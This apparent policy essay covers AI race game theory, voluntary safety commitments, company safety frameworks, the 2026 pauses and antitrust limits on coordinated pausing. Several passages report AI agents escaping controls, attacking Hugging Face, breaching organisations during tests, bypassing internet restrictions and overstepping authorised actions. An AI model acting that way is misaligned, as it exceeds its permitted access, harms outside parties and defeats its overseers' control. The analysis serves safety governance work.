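Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, look for changes that would make care the rational choice. They identify five, which correspond closely to the parts of the two-developer game:

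- high trust, or a greater expected chance that the other developer will be careful
- shared upside, or a larger reward when both are careful (the 3)
- low exposure, or a smaller loss for a careful developer whose rival is fast (the 0)
- low advantage, or a smaller reward for the only fast developer (the 4)
- shared downside, or a worse result when both are fast (the 1)

Trust alone cannot solve the original game. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Its expected payoff is then 3p from care and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from speed. Speed's expected payoff is higher by 1 even if the developer trusts its rival completely.

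Now suppose that customers avoid a company that rushes ahead alone, so its payoff drops from 4 to 2.5. Care is still worth 3p, but speed is worth only 1.5p + 1, so care is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. Anything that builds a company's confidence in its rival, such as publishing test results or letting outsiders check them, can then change what companies do. Askell and colleagues add that trust can grow or collapse in a cycle, because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back.

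They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because saving a little time may then decide who is first. OpenAI's 2018 charter tried to address this by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Such a promise makes cooperating less risky for the other project, but only if its developers believe the promise. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their safety frameworks to take into account what less careful rivals do.

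### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether companies could agree to be punished for cheating. In its evolutionary model, developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most rather than calculate the best move. Pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but a disaster can wipe out everything it has earned.

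Without an agreement, whether developers act safely depends on how likely the disaster is. In this example, if the probability is below about 33 per cent, unsafe development is best for the developers both individually and as a group. Above about 78 per cent, they tend towards safety without outside pressure. Between those figures, the group would do better if everyone developed AI safely, but unsafe strategies spread.

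Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to be safe. If one breaks the promise, the other can punish it by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher, or an outside institution can punish it. A developer that never promises faces no penalty. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to promise safety, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage over a committed developer. But when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made promises and broke them.

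When the risk of disaster was low, developers that openly refused to commit did best. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage of voluntary promises, because a penalty on all risk-taking would have suppressed useful innovation. That conclusion depends on their model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If the model included harm to the public, society would want safety at much lower probabilities of disaster.

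It is also unclear how one AI company would slow down another. A company could stop sharing research with a rival that broke its promise, or publicise the breach, which is close to Han and colleagues' suggestion of damaging the cheat's reputation. Companies that take stronger measures against a rival may face antitrust problems.

### Accidents, customers and shared losses

Many people object that AI development is not a pure race. A developer hopes to sell its products for years, and an accident can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and invite regulation. Companies sometimes give up a commercial opportunity while they work on safety. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. Outsiders cannot tell how far safety drove that decision, but a company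 that cared only about speed would not be expected to announce it.

The objection's effect on the game depends on who bears the loss from an accident. If the fast developer bears all of it, both payoffs for speed, the 4 and the 1, fall. Speed was ahead by only 1 in each case, so an expected loss above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game with a private loss of this kind. An unsafe move earns more in every round, but it raises the chance that the company will lose all its earnings, including any prize, while its rival keeps its own.

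Other losses spread across the industry. After a serious accident, frightened customers might avoid every AI company, or Congress might restrict all of them. Suppose each company that develops quickly creates an expected loss of 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for its rival. The table compares this with a case where the company alone bears an accident loss of 1.5.

| | Original game | Fast developer bears a cost of 1.5 | Each fast developer costs both companies 0.5 |
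|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both fast | 1 each | −0.5 each | 0 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 and 0 | 2.5 and 0 | 3.5 and −0.5 |
| Better choice in a single round | Speed | Care | Speed |
| Lowest d at which care lasts, if detection takes one round | 0.33 | Any | 0.14 |

Shared losses do not lead to cooperation in a single round here, because a developer ignores the half of the loss that falls on its rival. They help a lot when the game repeats, because cheating now gains only 0.5 and the punishment is worse when both companies suffer from each other's speed.

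The objection is therefore right about some accidents, especially ordinary failures that customers notice and can trace to one product. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why it is weaker for frontier AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The July attack, for example, hit Hugging Face and not OpenAI. A developer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

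Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how competition can lead labs to move dangerously fast even when a catastrophe would ruin them all. In his model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Each lab still counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry. The labs complete a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent.

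Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, so they are assumptions, not forecasts, and comparing the model's results is more informative than the individual figures. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each lab still chose alone, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. In this model, the labs have a strong shared interest in survival, but the hope of beating the others to the prize largely outweighs it. Extra safety work is only a partial solution. When Gan raises every lab's spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

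### Developers outside the agreement

Even if the leading companies trusted each other, they would have to consider companies outside their agreement, which could free-ride by benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. If two developers slow down and a third does not, the third faces less danger from the other two and has a better chance of winning their customers. It may therefore want the agreement to survive without wanting to join it.

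If the members of an agreement promise to stay careful only while outsiders do, one careless outsider can end the agreement for everyone. A company usually releases the same model to the whole market, so if it speeds up to match an outsider, it also speeds up against its partners. The successful developers in Han and colleagues' model used this conditional strategy, but they raced in pairs and could treat each opponent differently.

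This problem is less serious when the outsider is far behind, because a distant rival takes few customers and the members can ignore it for a while. But the more they slow down, the faster it catches up. A group of leading companies may therefore be able to delay for weeks to finish safety tests, but not pause for years. In Gan's model, a lab that adopts the coordinated pace alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

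Foreign developers are especially hard to bring in because an American industry body has little leverage over those that do not depend on American customers, investors or suppliers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules may lead countries to compete for them, much as the companies compete with each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments could restrain each other, provided both thought the danger was great enough and could see what the other was doing.

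Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall every copy afterward. By contrast, a company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it or repair a safeguard. Outsiders can also build on a published model without paying for the original research, which narrows the lead that gives careful companies time to take precautions.

Yet openness could in principle end the race. Gan considers a case in which every lab publishes all its findings about capabilities at once. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing, and the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set. He says real releases fall short of this. They come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever is published. A developer that publishes an old model while racing in private on the next one helps outsiders catch up and still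 has reason to rush.

Members of a safety agreement can try to attract other companies by sharing safety research or warnings about attacks with those that sign. This may persuade a company that is nearly indifferent about joining, but it will not persuade one that expects to take the lead by staying out.

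## Do voluntary commitments hold?

Any private agreement among AI companies would rest on promises, so it matters how well the companies have kept earlier ones. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to look for flaws in their models by attacking them, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to label AI-generated audio and images, and to publicly report their models' capabilities. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Congress has passed none, so these temporary commitments have now been in place for more than three years.

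### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for the answers in what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

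The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues think the White House should have tailored its commitments to different kinds of company.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. High scores can also be misleading. Labelling had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half the signatories passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms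 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but that is good advertising and they would probably have done it anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Companies seem to have done best on the promises that were easy to keep. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments' design, because the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did.

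### Seoul and the missing frameworks

The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company would set out the thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable. The law firm Freshfields notes that each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below them. The companies were to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

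Many of the promised safety frameworks were late or incomplete. At the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 signatories' frameworks as of December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

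Twelve of 20 companies published a framework, a step anyone can verify by visiting their websites. The other eight faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when a valuable model is ready for release.

### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than what companies promised. Its fourth edition, published in July, compares nine developers on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June and survey responses from five of the companies. They gave each company a letter grade in their own areas of expertise, and the institute averaged these grades.

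| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute admits it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so the grades partly measure agreement with that view. The ranking is more reliable than the letter grades, since Wang and colleagues used different criteria and also put OpenAI and Anthropic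 in the top two places.

### How a company binds itself

A safety framework is a rule that a company writes for itself, usually in "if-then" form. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the company must have filters that withstand a week of attack by skilled testers. If the filters fail sooner, the company must improve them or hold the model back.

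A voluntary safety rule can restrain a company because executives adopt it before they know which model it will affect. Once a launch date is set and customers are waiting, executives have a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. But the rule works only if its threshold is clear and someone can insist that the company follow it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The criteria are harsh for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched its best-scoring peer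 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could do much better by adopting practices their peers already have.

The wording of the frameworks is more worrying than the totals. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. None scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and it is often unclear who has the final say. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

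Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tests accountability by three conditions: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. A framework that the company interprets, enforces and amends by itself meets at most the first condition. Rost compares six ways of overseeing AI and calls voluntary commitments the weakest design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

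California's SB 53 added fines for large developers that violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage vagueness, because a company that writes "may consider pausing" is harder to fine than one that writes "will pause".

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

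Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The careful developer would also fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

OpenAI had made a narrower change in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which now allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

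That last condition keeps companies from repeatedly relaxing their safeguards in response to each other, provided that they judge their own safeguards honestly. Suppose two companies each promise only to be as careful as the other. If the first relaxes a safeguard, the second may do the same, and the first can then relax again. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. But if each company must stay more protective than the other, the less careful one cannot use the clause, and the more careful one can relax its safeguards only while they remain stronger than the other's.

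A conditional promise can also be easier to believe than an absolute one. A company that has promised to stop no matter what may later find that stopping would ruin it and protect nobody. It would then be tempted to reinterpret its test results or hastily rewrite its policy. If it publishes an exception in advance, outsiders at least know what to expect.

The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute behind the index wants Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

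Anthropic's argument is serious, because a lone pause might do little for public safety if several rivals were only weeks behind. But a developer with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, even if it has made no pledge. The old pledge mattered most when safeguards were inadequate and rivals were close, and the revision removed it for that case. The Seoul promise is also hard to rely on now that four of the leading signatories have loosened the policies meant to carry it out.

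Some companies now offer a different conditional promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the offers specifies what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A promise to stop if rivals stop is still better than a warning that a company may relax if rivals do, because it gives rivals a reason to be careful. But it doesn't bind any company until someone can verify that the others have stopped.

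### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies made new promises, this time to Donald Trump, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's clause on models that hack with the escapes that summer.

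The text is one page long and describes four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met members of the president's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for each layer.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. Ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. | Announce a process by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. |
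| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. | Form the team by 31 December 2026. |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work. | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the controls, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and ensure that the company fixes problems. | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. |

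The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The accord lacks much of what would make these layers effective. The National Law Review observes that it does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications or testing methods, or require anyone to publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the directors do not have to delay a release in the meantime. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it.

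Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. The vice president stressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a turn towards lighter oversight after the president's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

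Yet the accord states near its end, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." According to the National Law Review, the accord may therefore matter more as a model for a statute than for anything it does now. Congress could keep the four layers and add the missing rules on independence, methods and reporting. But the quoted sentence sets no date or condition for codifying the steps, and a company that opposes legislation could just as easily cite the accord as proof that none is needed.

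After nine weeks, the signatories had produced a timetable. That is some progress on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder to learn what the auditor saw. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter only in mid-October. The White House statement on the December meeting announced future steps without reporting a completed audit.

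### Companies that stopped anyway

In the second half of 2026, several developers gave up time or sales without being ordered to. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

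OpenAI then went further, saying in late September that it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions had a cost because rivals did not stop. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's conduct is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes stop alone. But the stops were partial, and some were short. Two weeks is about a quarter of the average gap between a leading developer's releases, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its August pause. Nobody outside the companies knows how much revenue they lost.

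The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive within days of its release in June, the *AI Safety Index* reports, so this well-known withdrawal was not voluntary. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Incidents best explain the timing of the voluntary pauses. OpenAI paused in August after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause also point to an earlier incident but differ on which one. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

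The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because companies often disclosed a failure and their response to it at about the same time. They also had reason to fear government action. By mid-September a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and Axios later reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The pauses were "unforced" only in the sense that nobody had ordered the companies to stop, and a company may pause partly to show investigators that an order is unnecessary.

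There is some evidence that the frameworks mattered too. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. An if-then rule should work this way, with a capability triggering a safeguard before the model is released to the public. In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released the model anyway, but the framework changed the terms of the release by limiting the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

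In 2026 companies mostly paused after an embarrassing failure rather than when a model crossed a published threshold, which suggests that frameworks were not the main cause. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to its own judgment rather than a published standard. The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of test results before the model reached any customer, although by then the company had spent two months dealing with the consequences of earlier escapes.

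This kind of restraint depends on small accidents happening before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and gave several companies a reason to tighten their controls, but a developer whose first serious failure was a catastrophe would have had no such warning.

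## Can rival companies lawfully agree on safety rules or a slower pace?

Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, may stop several AI developers from agreeing to pause together, though it does not stop one from pausing alone. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing something close to such an agreement.

### The calls to slow down

The employees' letter in July had asked the US government to support an international effort. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a larger role for companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and he worried that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted each developer to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic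 promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

The antitrust problem comes from coordination among companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what that coordination might involve. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet agreed alignment standards before training it further or releasing it. Companies could also agree to limit their computing power, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some coordination was "legally challenging". He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says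 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposals, as did Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also called xAI). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports, however, that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. His version would let companies keep racing in private. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

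Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* says the complaint cites the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier, although employees, not their companies, signed that letter. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

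### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove an agreement, because companies that make the same choice independently do not violate section 1, even if they watch each other closely. The subscribers may therefore lose if they can show only that several executives praised the same essay. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what companies say and do.

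Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products.

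Courts sometimes weigh the harms and benefits of an output limit if the product could not exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court did this in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) because teams need common rules to have a league at all, but it still struck down the NCAA's cap on televised college football games. AI companies would find it harder to persuade a court to do this, since each can make its product without the others.

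A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the harm it caused. Suppose a court found that a six-month slowdown had made each of 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less. The harm would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a safety agreement that would probably survive in court, because defending it could take years.

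### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception for their industry.

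AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the same argument. Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count lives saved as a benefit, because it is supposed to judge the agreement's effects on competition. The companies would have a stronger case if they showed that their agreement helps the market work. For example, a common safety test could let customers compare models they cannot assess themselves, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety.

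In its 1978 decision, the Court also said that a profession's ethical norms may sometimes regulate and promote competition, and that judges should weigh them when they do. Building on this line of cases, O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, suggests that AI engineers could adopt professional standards against building unsafe systems, as engineers and other "learned professions" do in their fields. A court might then apply the rule of reason to an agreement it would otherwise condemn outright. This would only let the engineers defend the standards, and O'Keefe does not claim that they would win. A court also might not treat AI engineering as a learned profession, particularly if a handful of employers wrote the rules.

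Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies than with the engineers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The distinction is reasonable, but no company can rely on it until a court accepts it.

### From shared warnings to joint delays

The legal risk depends largely on whether companies still make their own decisions about what to build and when to sell it.

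| Joint action | Legal risk | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and technical warnings | Low | Adding prices, costs, customers or release plans |
| Writing technical standards | Low to moderate | Excluding rivals, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| Refusing to deploy a model that has not passed a test | High if companies promise each other; low if each decides alone | Making the promise binding, or using the test to keep out competitors |
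| Agreeing to delay training or release | Highest | Fixing common dates or limits, with penalties for a company that moves early |

Companies have clearer permission to share warnings than to cooperate in other ways. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning would cover reports of AI incidents, weaknesses in models and ways to defend them. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI could tell its rivals how the agents escaped and which controls failed, but it should leave out the model's planned release date.

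Standards are riskier because they affect the products themselves. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, describes the European case against German carmakers. The carmakers legitimately discussed technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. An AI standard should therefore set a minimum that companies remain free to exceed.

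A rule against deploying untested models could protect the public more than either of these, but it also restricts supply. O'Keefe notes that courts usually condemn joint boycotts outright, including a joint refusal to make certain products. A developer can reduce its legal risk by announcing its own rule and applying it whatever its rivals do. Some developers have offered to pause if others verifiably pause too, which is riskier. Such an offer is not an agreement by itself, but a rival may create one by accepting it.

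Developers that sell in Europe would also have to comply with EU competition law, even if Congress exempted them from American antitrust law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers and concludes that several could infringe this rule. Article 101 does allow some agreements that improve products or technology, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction is necessary.

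### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most developed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. Felstead sets out how it works:

1. Assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
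4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that one company's new model can break into hospital computers without human help. The company stops training it, and two rivals with similar models stop as well. Researchers then find a way to block the attacks, and all three companies resume training after their models pass a new test. All three lose time, but the first company does not fall behind the other two for having tested honestly.

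Alaga and Schuett describe versions with different degrees of commitment. The table compares three of them with a pause required by law, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution.

| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who verifies it | Who ends it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Nobody has a right to check | Each developer | Low |
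| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model fails the agreed test | The developers, or a checker they appoint | The developers, under the agreed thresholds | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that each developer hires separately | The auditor, if its contracts provide for this | The auditor, under the thresholds in its contracts | Moderate to high |
| Legal duty | The authority that applies the statute | The authority or its inspectors | The authority | Low |

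The shared auditor makes the scheme easier to defend, because the developers sign contracts with the auditor rather than with each other. But Felstead points out that one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's product. If each company signs only because it knows the others are signing, a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

Felstead also identifies a conflict between making a pause hold and limiting legal risk, which careful drafting cannot fully remove. A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and penalise cheating, but a plaintiff would use the same features to prove that an agreement existed and what it required. Companies can reduce their legal risk by making the arrangement vaguer, but then they have less reason to trust each other.

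The notice in the third step has to describe the danger well enough for other developers to recognise similar models, but this may also reveal how far ahead the first developer is. An auditor could describe the dangerous capability without giving the company's name or planned release date, though with so few frontier developers, rivals might guess which company it was.

### What protection is available

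The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research in two ways. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff recovers only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. In 2004, Congress extended this protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research. Developers could therefore use it to run a joint laboratory that studies how models deceive users, but probably not to stop each other from training new models. Because of these limits, Holland & Knight calls the protection partial.

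Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In September Stanley Woodward, who was leading the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In the subscribers' case, for example, it might persuade a judge without ending the litigation.

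Companies have little general guidance. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the Justice Department and the FTC began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued it by July. Woodward's department was considering guidance on AI safety in September. On 17 November, antitrust experts answering a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for guidance, and several recommended business review letters.

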